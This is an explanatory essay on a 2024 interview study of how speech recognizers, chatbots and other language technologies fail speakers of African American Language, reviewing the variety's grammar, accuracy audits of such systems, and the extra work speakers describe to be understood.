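# What Language Technology Failures Cost African American Language Speakers: The 2024 Study by Cunningham, Blodgett and Colleagues

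## African American Language and the question the study asked

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of American English with its own patterns of grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Many but not all African Americans speak it, as do some people who are not African American. Researchers have repeatedly found that voice assistants, dictation programs and other software make more mistakes with AAL than with White Mainstream English (WME), the socially dominant variety that most people know as Standard American English. In *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities on African American Language* (2024), Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues interviewed 19 AAL speakers to learn how these mistakes affect them.

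AAL has several other names, most often African American English (AAE) and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The linguist Taylor Jones explained the differences in *What's in a name?*, a 2020 Language Jones blog post. Including "English" in the name can suggest a position in an old dispute about the variety's origins. Some linguists think it began as a form of English, while others think it began as a creole, a new language formed through contact between groups with no shared language, and later became more like English. "Vernacular" means roughly "casual", but AAL also has a formal register, which Jones illustrates with a speech by Martin Luther King Jr. "Ebonics" originally covered the speech of African-descended people in many countries, and linguists dropped the term after the press turned it into an insult in the 1990s.

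The names do not always refer to the same speakers. AAVE often means the speech furthest from the standard, while AAL covers a whole range. ORAAL's *What is African American Language?*, a page from a public resource run by linguists at the University of Oregon, describes that range as a continuum on which no speaker has to use every feature. It says this is why the speakers are hard to count.

### Three pieces of grammar

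The best-known feature is habitual "be". Rickford (1997), in *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*, contrasts "He runnin" (he is running) with "He be runnin" (he is usually running). WME has no verb form for this distinction and needs a word such as "usually". Speakers also observe limits on where "be" can be used. APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on the variety, part of an atlas of language structures, gives "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" as a good sentence and "That baptismal pool be behind the choir stands" as a bad one. Both would be acceptable if "be" were only a careless "is", but it marks something habitual. Pools can be behind the choir stands in church after church, whereas the location of a single pool is fixed.

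AAL speakers can also leave out "is" and "are". A speaker recorded in ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns* says "He nice." AAL speakers do not leave out "am", so "I coming over" is as wrong in AAL as in WME, and they rarely drop the verb at the end of a clause. In "She be telling people she eight", an example from APiCS Online's *Uses of the habitual marker*, "be" marks the habit and the speaker leaves out "is" before "eight".

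"Finna" marks the near future, as in "I'm finna get lunch." Language Log, a blog by linguists, traces it to "fixing to", or possibly "fitting to", and puts its meaning closer to "about to" than to "going to". A listener who does not know the word can cause serious harm by misunderstanding it. *Language on Trial* (King and Rickford, 2023) describes a police transcript of a 2015 jail call in which the speaker said "I'm fitna be admitted", using a variant of "finna". The transcript had "I'm fit to be admitted", which turned a remark about timing into something like consent.

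AAL pronunciation also follows rules, which matters for any technology that processes speech. AAL speakers may drop the last consonant of "test" or "hand", but they keep the "t" in "pant". According to Rickford, speakers can drop the final consonant only if the vocal cords vibrate for both of the last two consonants or for neither.

Because of regularities like these, linguists reject the idea that AAL is faulty English. In December 1996, the school board in Oakland, California, resolved to recognize the variety and take it into account in teaching Standard English, and most of the public reaction was scornful. A few weeks later the Linguistic Society of America, in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), called the variety systematic and rule-governed like every other, and described labels such as "slang", "lazy" and "broken English" as incorrect and demeaning. AAL has slang,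 a small and changing stock of words, as WME does, but its grammar sets it apart. Linguists still regard AAL as systematic and rule-governed. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) restate this in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* and add that people outside linguistics still dispute it.

How well outsiders understand AAL is less settled. Rickford wrote in 1997 that its speakers can easily communicate with other Americans, but the same article reports a test that suggests otherwise. Rickford gave 25 white and 25 Black Americans the sentence "She bin married", with stress on "bin", and asked whether the woman was still married. The sentence means that she is, and has been for a long time. This was understood by 23 of the Black respondents and 8 of the white respondents. Jones sees growing evidence that people who do not speak AAL fail to understand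 much of it, often without noticing.

### What speakers face

Some of the trouble AAL speakers face comes from misunderstanding and some from contempt, and it is often hard to tell which. The most detailed evidence comes from the courtroom. Rachel Jeantel, a friend of the murdered teenager Trayvon Martin, testified for almost six hours at the 2013 trial of George Zimmerman, but her testimony played no part in the jury's deliberations. One juror later said that Jeantel used unfamiliar phrases and was not credible. King and Rickford do not claim that this decided the verdict, and they list several other possible causes. They also cite an experiment by Courtney Kurinec and Charles Weaver in which jurors found AAL-speaking witnesses and defendants less credible and less educated than speakers of mainstream English, and returned more guilty verdicts.

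Even court reporters often transcribe AAL incorrectly. Jones and three co-authors played recordings of AAL sentences to 27 working court reporters in Philadelphia, about a third of the city's official pool. Reporters must be certified as 95% accurate to do the job. According to Language Jones, they got 82.9% of the words right but only 59.5% of the sentences, and could correctly paraphrase about a third of what they heard. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones.

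The classic work on housing, *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999), showed that landlords discriminate based on a telephone call alone. Landlords made fewer appointments with Black and Latino callers in neighborhoods with more white residents. Listeners could identify a caller's dialect from the word "hello".

Teachers routinely assess AAL-speaking children against WME norms. Black pupils in Ann Arbor, Michigan, sued over this in the 1970s, and the judge ordered the district to identify the children who spoke the variety, teach them to read Standard English and improve teachers' attitudes to their speech. The Conference on College Composition and Communication, a professional body of writing teachers, holds that those attitudes, not the variety itself, are the obstacle to learning. Some experimental evidence supports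 teaching that treats AAL as a system. Rickford reports that students near Chicago who spent eleven weeks comparing the two grammars cut the AAL features in their Standard English writing by 59%, while a conventionally taught group used 8.5% more of them.

King and Rickford offer thinner evidence on work. They cite two cases, neither involving an AAL speaker. In one, an employer refused to promote a Hawaiian Creole speaker to reading the weather on air. In the other, the contract of a school librarian from India was not renewed. The legal point is still relevant to AAL speakers. American employers may act on an accent if it interferes with the job, and an employer's sense of what interferes can itself rest on prejudice. It is unclear whether the law protects speakers of a dialect of English at all.

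Faced with this, some AAL speakers code-switch, changing from AAL to WME to suit the listener or the setting. Surveys provide a rough measure of code-switching in a broader sense. In 2019 the Pew Research Center found that four in ten Black adults often or sometimes felt a need to change how they talk around people of other races and ethnicities. A third of white adults said the same, which suggests that some of the answers reflected ordinary tact. Among Black adults, the figure was 48% for college graduates and 37% for the rest. The racial gap was much wider in a survey about work by the job site Indeed. HR Brew's *More than a third of Black, Hispanic workers report code-switching* (2024) gives its figures as 34% for Black workers and 12% for white workers. Both surveys cover Black respondents in general, and Indeed's includes mannerisms as well as language, so neither shows how many AAL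 speakers switch to WME.

Speakers lose something when they switch away from AAL, which many value as a mark of identity and community. King and Rickford favor offering help with mainstream English to those who want it, but they are uneasy about putting the burden of adjusting on the people who suffer the prejudice.

### Counting a machine's mistakes

Cunningham and colleagues defined a language technology for their participants as any program, application or device that can analyze, produce, modify or respond to human text and speech. Examples include autocorrect, chatbots and automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text for captions, for dictation or as the first step in a voice assistant's reply.

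Engineers usually score ASR by word error rate. They line up the program's output with a transcript of what the person actually said and count three kinds of error: substitutions (S), where a wrong word replaces the right one; deletions (D), where a word is missing; and insertions (I), where the output has an extra word. They then divide by the number of words spoken (N):

**Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N**

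In an invented example, someone says "He finna leave because he be working nights", and the program returns "He fit to leave because he working nights".

| Spoken | he | finna | – | leave | because | he | be | working | nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | he | fit | to | leave | because | he | – | working | nights |
| **Error** | | S | I | | | | D | | |

With three errors and eight spoken words, the word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

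The formula gives every word the same weight. Dropping "be" counts as one error, and so does writing "cause" for "because", but only dropping "be" changes the meaning, from working nights as a rule to working nights now. The rate also depends on the human transcript used for comparison. If the transcriber wrote "fixing to" where the speaker said "finna", the formula would count a program's correct "finna" as wrong.

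A performance disparity is a difference in how accurately a system handles the language of two groups. If a speech recognizer has a word error rate of 10% for WME speakers and 20% for AAL speakers, the disparity is ten percentage points. The disparity doesn't measure how speakers respond to the errors, which they may ignore, or which may lead them to repeat the sentence in another voice or give up on the device.

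### From error to harm

Damage from a system is a fairness-related harm when it falls unfairly on a particular social group. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in systems that process text and used an existing scheme to sort the harms. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group negatively, demeans it or leaves it out.

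The review classes unequal performance as a representational harm, alongside denigrating language. The two fit awkwardly in one category, as the review's own case study on AAL shows. Parsers, which work out the structure of a sentence, do less well on text with AAL features, and this makes tools less useful to the writer. Toxicity detectors, which look for abusive posts, score tweets with AAL features as more offensive than tweets without them. A false toxicity score amounts to an insult, and it may also get the post removed or push the writer to change how they write.

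In practice, one failure can do both. A grammar checker that flags "he be working" as an error performs badly on AAL and also presents a well-formed sentence to the writer as wrong. De Timmerman and colleagues add that when people must use such a system to reach a service, misreading their language can keep them from getting it.

Blodgett and colleagues complained that researchers often named harms without studying them. Thirty of the 146 papers gave allocational harms as a motive, and four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. They wanted researchers to ask, among other things, what extra burdens fall on communities for whom the systems work badly.

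### The 2024 study

Su Lin Blodgett, Hal Daumé III and Hanna Wallach, who co-wrote that review, also co-wrote the interview study. Their background is in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Christina Harrington and Michael Madaio work in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, and Harrington had led earlier research on Black older adults and voice assistants. The first author, Jay Cunningham, was at the University of Washington and did the work as a research intern with Microsoft Research's FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) group. The other five all had posts at Microsoft Research or Google Research, and Daumé and Harrington also had university posts. Microsoft and Google both sell products of the kind the participants discussed.

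The paper appeared in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics: ACL 2024*, a companion publication to the field's main conference. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues had compared speech recognizers' accuracy for Black and white speakers. They wrote that the disparities they found might actively harm African American communities, but they did not examine the speakers' experiences. Cunningham and colleagues therefore asked, "What fairness-related harms might AAL speakers encounter when using language technologies?"

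They concluded that AAL speakers often do invisible labor to make the technology work, such as correcting a program's output or switching to WME, and that accuracy figures do not measure this effort. The speakers connected the failures to the absence of people like them from the technology's design and the data behind it.

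## What measurements of text and speech show

Researchers had measured performance disparities for years before the 2024 interviews. Some of the earliest figures for AAL came from Blodgett's doctoral research at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which focused on written language.

### Finding AAL on Twitter

Researchers need a lot of AAL text to test software on it, but tweets aren't labeled by dialect. Searching for known AAL words finds only the usage researchers already expect. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) instead started from the places where people tweeted.

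They took an archive of 16 billion public tweets from 2013 and kept those with coordinates inside a census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. To focus on casual conversation, they dropped retweets, posts with links and posts by anyone with 1,000 or more followers. This left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. For each tweet, they looked up the white, Black, Hispanic and Asian shares of the block group's population, then averaged these shares across each user's tweets.

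The averages describe places, so a white resident of a mostly Black neighborhood gets the same numbers as the neighbors. The researchers therefore added a statistical model of words. It has four lists, one for each census group, and each list gives a probability for every word in a vocabulary of about 192,000. A computer went through the whole collection 300 times and assigned each word in each tweet to one of the lists, with these odds:

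**P(list k) ∝ (how common the word is on list k) × (nₖ + 10cₖ) / (n + 10)**

Here n is the number of other words in the tweet, nₖ is how many of them are currently on list k, and cₖ is that group's share in the user's census average. The researchers chose the 10, which gives the census average the weight of ten words, about the length of an average tweet. If a user's census average is 70% Black and three of a tweet's five other words are on the Black-associated list, the last factor is (3 + 7) / (5 + 10), or 0.67.

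Each pass added words typical of Black neighborhoods to one list, then grouped tweets that used those words with that list. A tweet from a mostly Black neighborhood could still be left out of the group if its words better matched another list. The researchers kept users with at least 80% of their words on the Black-associated list and less than 5% on the Hispanic and Asian lists combined. These users wrote 830,000 tweets. The same procedure produced 7.3 million "white-aligned" tweets for comparison.

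The model was given no information about AAL grammar or pronunciation, so both could be used to check its results. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAL pronunciation, all but "brotha", which is now in general use, were more likely on the Black-associated list. "Iont", for "I don't", was about 930 times as likely there as on the other lists. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in the Black-aligned set of tweets as in the white-aligned set.

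The tweets are still only AAL-like. In a follow-up paper, *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) hesitated to call them an AAL collection because the method finds language associated with certain neighborhoods. The method also misses AAL speakers who tweet in WME.

### Language identifiers and parsers

A language identifier labels text by language. Analysts often run one first and discard whatever it does not label as English, so any English message it mislabels is left out of the analysis. The popular program langid.py labeled the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence.

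In the 2016 study, the language identifier langid.py classified 13.2% of the AAL-like tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. The researchers read 300 tweets that langid.py or Twitter's identifier had classified as non-English and found only three clearly in another language.

Length could explain part of this gap, because the language of short tweets is harder to identify and the most strongly AAL-like tweets tend to be short. Blodgett and O'Connor therefore sorted tweets into four length groups and drew 2,500 AAL-like and 2,500 white-aligned tweets from each, 20,000 in all. They tested langid.py and three company systems on these tweets. The table gives the percentage of the shortest tweets that each system correctly labeled as English, and the gap in percentage points for three of the length groups.

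| Identifier | AAL-like, up to 5 words | White-aligned, up to 5 words | Gap, up to 5 words | Gap, 6–10 words | Gap, 11–15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 | 70.8 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 | 77.9 | 15.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 | 94.2 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Twitter | 54.0 | 73.7 | 19.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |

For three of the four systems, the gap was widest in the shortest tweets. Blodgett and O'Connor give a range of 6.6 to 19.7 points for the shortest tweets, but this leaves out langid.py's 2.8. On tweets of more than 15 words, Twitter's identifier did better with the AAL-like set, at 98.5% against 95.1%.

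Blodgett and O'Connor calculated how the largest gap would affect a survey of opinions about a politician, drawn from tweets that Twitter labels as English. Among tweets of five words or fewer, the English filter keeps 54.0% of the AAL-like ones and 73.7% of the white-aligned ones. Since 54.0 / 73.7 is 0.73, Black users' opinions would appear 27% less often than they should, relative to white users' opinions. These short tweets made up 41.7% of the AAL-like tweets, so the loss would matter. For tweets of six to ten words, the shortfall drops to about 4%, and Blodgett and O'Connor noted that the disparities were often only a few points.

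This fault was easy to fix. In 2016 Blodgett and colleagues had already built a correction that overrode langid.py and labeled a tweet as English when its words matched the Black, white or Hispanic lists closely enough. On tweets from 2014, the correction raised the share of AAL-like tweets recognized as English from 80.1% to 99.5%, almost the same as for white-aligned tweets.

Parsers had larger gaps. The 2016 team analyzed 100 white-aligned and 100 AAL-like tweets by hand and compared the output of two parsers with those analyses. One parser recovered 80.4% of the grammatical relations in the white-aligned tweets and 64.0% in the AAL-like ones. The other recovered 71.0% and 50.0%. In 2018 Blodgett, Johnny Wei and O'Connor extended the test, and parsers again did worse on the AAL-like tweets. Blodgett's 2021 dissertation, *Sociolinguistically Driven Approaches for Just Natural Language Processing*,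 brought this work together and describes sets of 250 tweets from each group.

### The 2020 audit of speech recognizers

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The 73 Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, a public collection of interviews with people who use AAL to varying degrees. The 42 white speakers came from a similar collection, Voices of California. The researchers cut the interviews into clips of 5 to 50 seconds and matched 2,141 clips from each collection by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length.

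The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Every speech recognition system had a large gap between the two groups. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had error rates of 27% and 15%, and Apple's, the least accurate, had rates of 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest average error rate, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women. If a transcript with an error rate above 50% is unusable, the systems failed on 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

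Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause. Speech recognizers at the time combined an acoustic model, which relates sounds to words, with a language model, which estimates which words are likely to come next. The systems could produce about 98% to 99% of the words spoken by either group, so vocabulary was not the problem.

The companies' language models were not public, so the researchers used three that were, including OpenAI's GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words, so a lower figure means more predictable text. GPT-2 was worse at predicting AAL grammar. For example, "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". Yet across all the clips, the Black speakers' words were more predictable, with a perplexity of 45 compared with 55 for the white speakers. The Black speakers used fewer different words, which makes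 prediction easier. Grammatical features of AAL were also rare in the clips. A linguist who coded 150 of them found an average of 3.5 AAL pronunciation features per clip but only 0.5 grammatical features.

The most direct test compared error rates on 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Microsoft's error rate was 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers, Apple's was 28% and 12%, and Google's was 17% and 11%, the smallest ratio. Because the words were the same, vocabulary and grammar could not explain the difference. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models caused the difference, probably because their developers had trained them on too little speech by Black people.

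### Differences between the recordings

The identical phrases still came from different recordings. All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East, and the interviewers had not used the same equipment everywhere. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged both problems but thought them unlikely to change the main result. Others have since given these problems more weight. According to *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025), Li and colleagues drew attention in 2024 to confounding factors such as audio quality. A confounding factor differs between two groups along with the thing under study, so either could have caused the result.

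Some of the audit's own figures help to judge the objection.

| Place | Speakers | Recording | AAL features per 100 words | Median word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | Black | 2004, cassette | 19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | Black | 2016, digital | 8.8 | 31% |
| Rochester, New York | Black | 2016, digital | 4.7 | 20% |
| Sacramento, California | white | 2014, digital | not counted | 18% |
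| Humboldt County, California | white | 2017, digital | not counted | 15% |

Princeville is the weakest evidence because its speakers used the most AAL features but were also recorded on old cassette tapes, which may have added errors. Washington and Rochester make a better comparison because their interviews belong to the same collection, and interviewers recorded both sets digitally in 2016. The Washington speakers used nearly twice as many AAL features, and their error rate was about 50% higher. Tape quality is unlikely to explain that difference, although Rochester had only 13 speakers and the two cities may differ in other ways. Differences in recording quality therefore cast more doubt on the exact size of the gap in error rates than on its existence.

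Scott and colleagues controlled for region by using only long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest. The speakers read words aloud in a fixed sentence, "write ___ today", under consistent recording conditions. Averaged over systems from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM, the word error rate was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. The gap was ten points each for Apple and Google, two for Amazon and zero for IBM. The average gap of five points is much smaller than the 16-point gap from 2020, but the tasks differed. People reading from a list have little chance to use AAL grammar and tend to pronounce words carefully. Each group also had only four speakers, so one unusual voice could move the average.

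### Where the gaps stand now

Scott and colleagues published in 2025 but ran their tests in 2022, so their figures do not describe the recognizers now on sale. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) studied how two widely used speech models represent the AAL feature of dropping the last consonant in words like "test". They trained small classifiers on the models' internal signals, using 6,760 examples from recordings made in Washington and Detroit. The classifiers could tell the full forms from the reduced ones and could often recover which consonant a speaker had dropped. The information needed to recognize such words therefore survives at least partway through these models, but the study did not measure how often the final transcripts are right.

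Evidence from other kinds of English suggests that newer and larger systems may not close the gap without special effort. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, comparing mainstream American or southern British speech with second-language and regional British Isles accents. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Developers had always tested their systems on mainstream American speech, but they considered a range of accents in only 12 of the 61 evaluations they reported. Metzger and colleagues did not test AAL, so their error rates do not apply to it.

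*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven chatbot models on multiple-choice questions in standard English and in AAL. All seven models, which are now old, were less accurate on the AAL versions. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science and from 82.1% to 74.5% in science and mathematics. Across the seven models, the drop in social science ranged from 6.4 to 15.3 percentage points. The drops were smaller on logic puzzles, where GPT-4 Turbo's scores differed by less than two points.

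A language model had converted the questions into AAL, so some may have become harder to understand in any dialect. When Zhou and colleagues asked AAL speakers to rate samples of the converted text for realism, the average was about 8 out of 10. When they converted questions back into standard English, about 94% of the meaning survived, so lost meaning could explain some of the drop. But artificial AAL may also be too easy for models. De Timmerman and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues in which questions rewritten by people reduced accuracy considerably more than questions with AAL features inserted by rule.

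In existing collections of paired text, the two versions can differ in more than dialect. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) examined one such collection in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. It pairs tweets from Blodgett's 2016 collection with "translations" into standard English by paid online workers. The workers were instructed to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, and many also removed swear words, which they had been told to keep. Other researchers had used these pairs to show that language models link AAL with less prestigious jobs and with crime. Some of that effect could come from the tweets' swearing and informality rather than their dialect.

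Harvey and colleagues used newly generated text to test Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in minoritized dialects of English, and typing errors widened the difference. The result covers these dialects as a group, so it does not give a figure for AAL.

De Timmerman and colleagues used the most natural material, 100 excerpts from real AAL interviews, to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, both from 2025. They asked each model whether an excerpt contained habitual "be", a missing "is" or one of three other features. In its best setting, Gemini found 98% of the cases, and 85% of its positive answers were correct. When the researchers had the models continue the conversations, AAL features appeared in 5% to 7.5% of the replies, compared with 14% of what the speakers had actually said next. A model can therefore recognize AAL and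 still answer mostly in WME. The researchers did not run the same test on WME conversations, so their figures don't measure a performance disparity.

Together, the recent tests support the claim that language models have answered questions in AAL less accurately than the same questions in standard English. For speech, the direct evidence of a gap is older, and the size of the gap today is uncertain.

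### What the scores leave out

By 2020 Blodgett had come to think that measurements of this kind were missing something important. Blodgett and colleagues included a case study of work on AAL in their survey of "bias" research, and in it criticized papers that included Blodgett's own from 2016 and 2018. They wrote that these papers simply compared how well systems performed on text with and without AAL features, as if AAL were one more difficult kind of input, and left out who its speakers are and how other people regard them.

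The survey argued that a score cannot be understood without those facts. A system that fails on AAL can reinforce existing prejudice against its speakers, while one that fails on some other unusual kind of text may only be a nuisance. Developers who see AAL only as a technical problem may also conclude that its speakers should adapt to the machine. The survey recommended that researchers study the lived experiences of the people affected and question who has the power to decide what gets built.

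As an illustration, they repeated a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about an Apple employee who worked on Siri, the company's voice assistant. The team was adding Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, and the employee asked about African American English. The boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market".

The 2024 interviews follow that recommendation, but the paper builds only loosely on Blodgett's three text studies and cites just the 2018 one on parsing. The stronger connection is in the people involved and the question they studied. Three of Blodgett's coauthors had ties to her dissertation. Hanna Wallach sat on the committee, and in the acknowledgments Blodgett thanked Hal Daumé III as a mentor and Michael Madaio as a friend who had inspired the research. In 2017, Blodgett and O'Connor had already suggested that the distance between the people who build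 language technology and the people who use it might be part of the problem. Black Americans, about 13% of the population, had been overrepresented among Twitter's early users but held 1% of the technical jobs at Facebook and Google.

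## What 19 speakers said in interviews

Cunningham and colleagues interviewed the 19 speakers between July and September 2021. The 12 women and 7 men were aged 22 to 59 and lived in 11 states. All identified as African American and as AAL speakers. The researchers recruited them through social media, word of mouth and a large technology company's internal boards.

Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The interviewer had a list of questions but could follow up on anything that came up. The interviewer and participant first agreed on a name for AAL. The interviewer then asked how the participant used it in their community and whether they had faced bias as a speaker. The next questions were about which kinds of technology the participant had used, their recent experiences with it, whether they had had bad experiences as an AAL speaker, and how those experiences were connected to bias in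 society. The last questions were about working with technology companies.

The researchers used thematic analysis, labeling passages in the transcripts and grouping the labels into broader themes. This method can reveal kinds of experience that nobody would have thought to ask about in a questionnaire, but it can't show how common they are.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that their participants probably don't reflect the full range of African Americans, or even of AAL speakers. Participants may have needed a smart device and an internet connection to have much to discuss, so the study may miss people with the least access to technology. Recruiting on a technology company's boards could have made this worse.

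In *Jay Cunningham*, a 2023 University of Washington profile, the study's first author recalls that Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, failed to understand his dialect when he was in high school. A researcher with this background may get franker answers, but may also be quicker to see a familiar pattern in them.

### The work of being understood

To get results from technology that did not work well for them, participants said they corrected its output, switched to WME without trying AAL first, asked another person to speak to the device, or gave up on speech and typed. Cunningham and colleagues call this invisible labor. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) widens the term to include the effort of holding back frustration and suppressing one's natural way of speaking.

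The workarounds have different drawbacks. Correcting a message takes time. Code-switching in advance saves that time, but speakers then have to monitor their own speech, even at home with nobody listening. Asking a friend to speak instead means losing some independence and privacy. Typing defeats the purpose of a voice assistant for someone who is driving or cooking.

All this comes from what participants said about themselves. Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, argue that people's words are often a poor guide to their behavior, and that researchers who rely on interviews tend to forget this. This is a good reason to distrust any estimate of frequency based on these interviews, since a person who remembers always switching to WME may do it half the time. But it is a weaker reason to doubt that the workarounds exist, because people are likely to know whether they have ever asked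 someone else to talk to their phone.

The interviews also can't show how much extra work AAL speakers do. Everyone corrects transcripts sometimes, and the study had no WME speakers for comparison and did not measure anyone's errors. AAL speakers probably do make more corrections, because speech recognizers got almost twice as many words wrong for Black speakers as for white speakers in a 2020 audit by Koenecke and colleagues. Code-switching is more clearly extra work. WME speakers may slow down or speak up for a machine, but they don't need to change dialect, because the machine already works best with theirs.

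### Effort that leaves no error

Code-switching can make a system look better than it is. In an invented example, a user would naturally say "remind me my mama be working late Fridays" but expects the assistant to get this wrong, so the user says "remind me that my mother works late on Fridays" instead. The assistant gets all nine words right, so the word error rate is zero, but the log doesn't record that the user rephrased the request.

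Suppose the same user makes ten requests of eight words each. The speech recognizer gets two words wrong in every AAL request and none in a WME request. If the user always speaks AAL, the word error rate is 20/80, or 25%. If the user switches to WME for eight of the ten requests, the rate is 4/80, or 5%. The whole improvement comes from the user switching to WME, because the recognizer is no better at AAL than before.

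This mainly affects figures companies calculate from their own products' logs. Koenecke and colleagues avoided it by using recordings of people talking to other people, so their error rates better reflect how recognizers handle AAL.

Code-switching also affects the data that companies use to improve their products. Google's *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* explains that Black users have been conditioned to change their voices for speech recognition, so data from Google's products "rarely contains organic speech". Howard University adds that code-switching makes even the AAL in such data difficult to use. Speakers switch because the recognizer is bad at AAL, and their switching can then deprive it of the AAL it would need to improve.

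One participant, P2, felt that the technology was "learning from everybody, just not me". Amazon's account of how Alexa learned from its users gives this some support. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that looked for requests people had rephrased after a failure. In one example, Alexa misheard "play imagine dragons" as "play maj and dragons".

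The system went through three months of anonymized logs from millions of customers. It grouped each customer's requests into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between one request and the next. A session ended in failure if, for instance, the user told Alexa to stop or gave up after Alexa couldn't find the music. Any session without a sign of failure counted as a success. The system then considered replacing a request A with a rephrasing B if, in simplified form:

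**(chance that users go from A to B) × (chance that B succeeds) > (chance that A succeeds)**

Suppose Alexa mishears "play imagine dragons" as "play maj and dragons". If 60% of the users it mishears repeat the request more clearly, and this works 90% of the time, then 54% of them succeed by repeating it. If the misheard version succeeds only 10% of the time, the system will start treating "maj and dragons" as "imagine dragons" for everyone. In live tests, Ponnusamy and colleagues found that the system reduced failures on reworded requests by more than 30%.

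Alexa learned from its customers collectively, relying on a pattern only when a minimum number of them shared it, so no single user could teach it anything by repeating a correction. It also could not learn from a user who switched to WME in advance, because it counted that session as a success. But Ponnusamy and colleagues did not study dialect, so it is unknown whether the system learned less from AAL speakers than from others.

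### Counting the work

Cunningham and colleagues want evaluations of language technology to take account of how people use it. They suggest using interviews and other qualitative methods, along with new counts of how often users correct a program's output, enter text by hand instead of using ASR, and code-switch to WME.

| What the user does | Effect on the word error rate | Proposed count | Difficulty |
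|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the output | Includes the errors but not the time spent on them | Corrections | People also edit because they change their minds |
| Switches to WME in advance | Lowers it | Code-switches | Requires knowing how the user would otherwise have spoken |
| Types instead | None, as there is no speech to score | Manual entries | People also type for privacy or because of noise |
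| Asks someone else to speak | Reflects the other person's speech | None | Looks like an ordinary request |

Corrections and manual entries should be fairly easy to count, since Amazon was already searching its logs for rephrased requests in 2019. Code-switching is much harder to count because a log contains only what the user chose to say. Researchers would need separate recordings of how the same person talks to friends or family.

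The counts would also need a comparison group, which the interviews lacked. If AAL speakers correct six messages in a hundred, that figure is hard to interpret without the same count for WME speakers. A falling count doesn't always show improvement, because people who have stopped using a device no longer correct it.

### Failure as a judgment on AAL

Participants also saw some failures as a judgment that AAL is not legitimate language. Their examples included Grammarly, a program that suggests corrections to writing, and problems with names. A name is right if its owner says or writes it that way, so there isn't even a WME rule to apply.

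Unlike some other speakers, P10 welcomed being corrected at work. A suggestion that is useful in a letter to a client can be insulting in a text to a cousin, so the harm depends partly on whether the writer wanted to use WME. A program that applies WME rules to everything doesn't let the writer choose.

P2 declined to call the technology racist. This is stronger evidence than it may seem, because the questions encouraged the opposite answer. The interviewer had already asked about bias against AAL speakers, then about negative experiences with technology, and then what participants saw as "the connection" between them, which assumes there is one. Participants who described a connection may well have believed in it beforehand, but we can't tell from the study how many would have brought it up unprompted.

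Cunningham and colleagues also had an ethical concern that asking people about their experiences as AAL speakers may have reinforced the idea that technology does not support AAL well and made participants feel more excluded.

Interviews are a reasonable way to learn how a technology failure feels to someone, and these show that it can feel like more than an inconvenience. They don't show how today's technology makes people feel, because most of the accounts are about voice assistants as they were in 2021.

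### Missing data and absent developers

Participants blamed the failures on a lack of Black developers and a lack of AAL in the data. This is evidence of how speakers understand the technology, but whether the explanations are correct depends on how companies built it.

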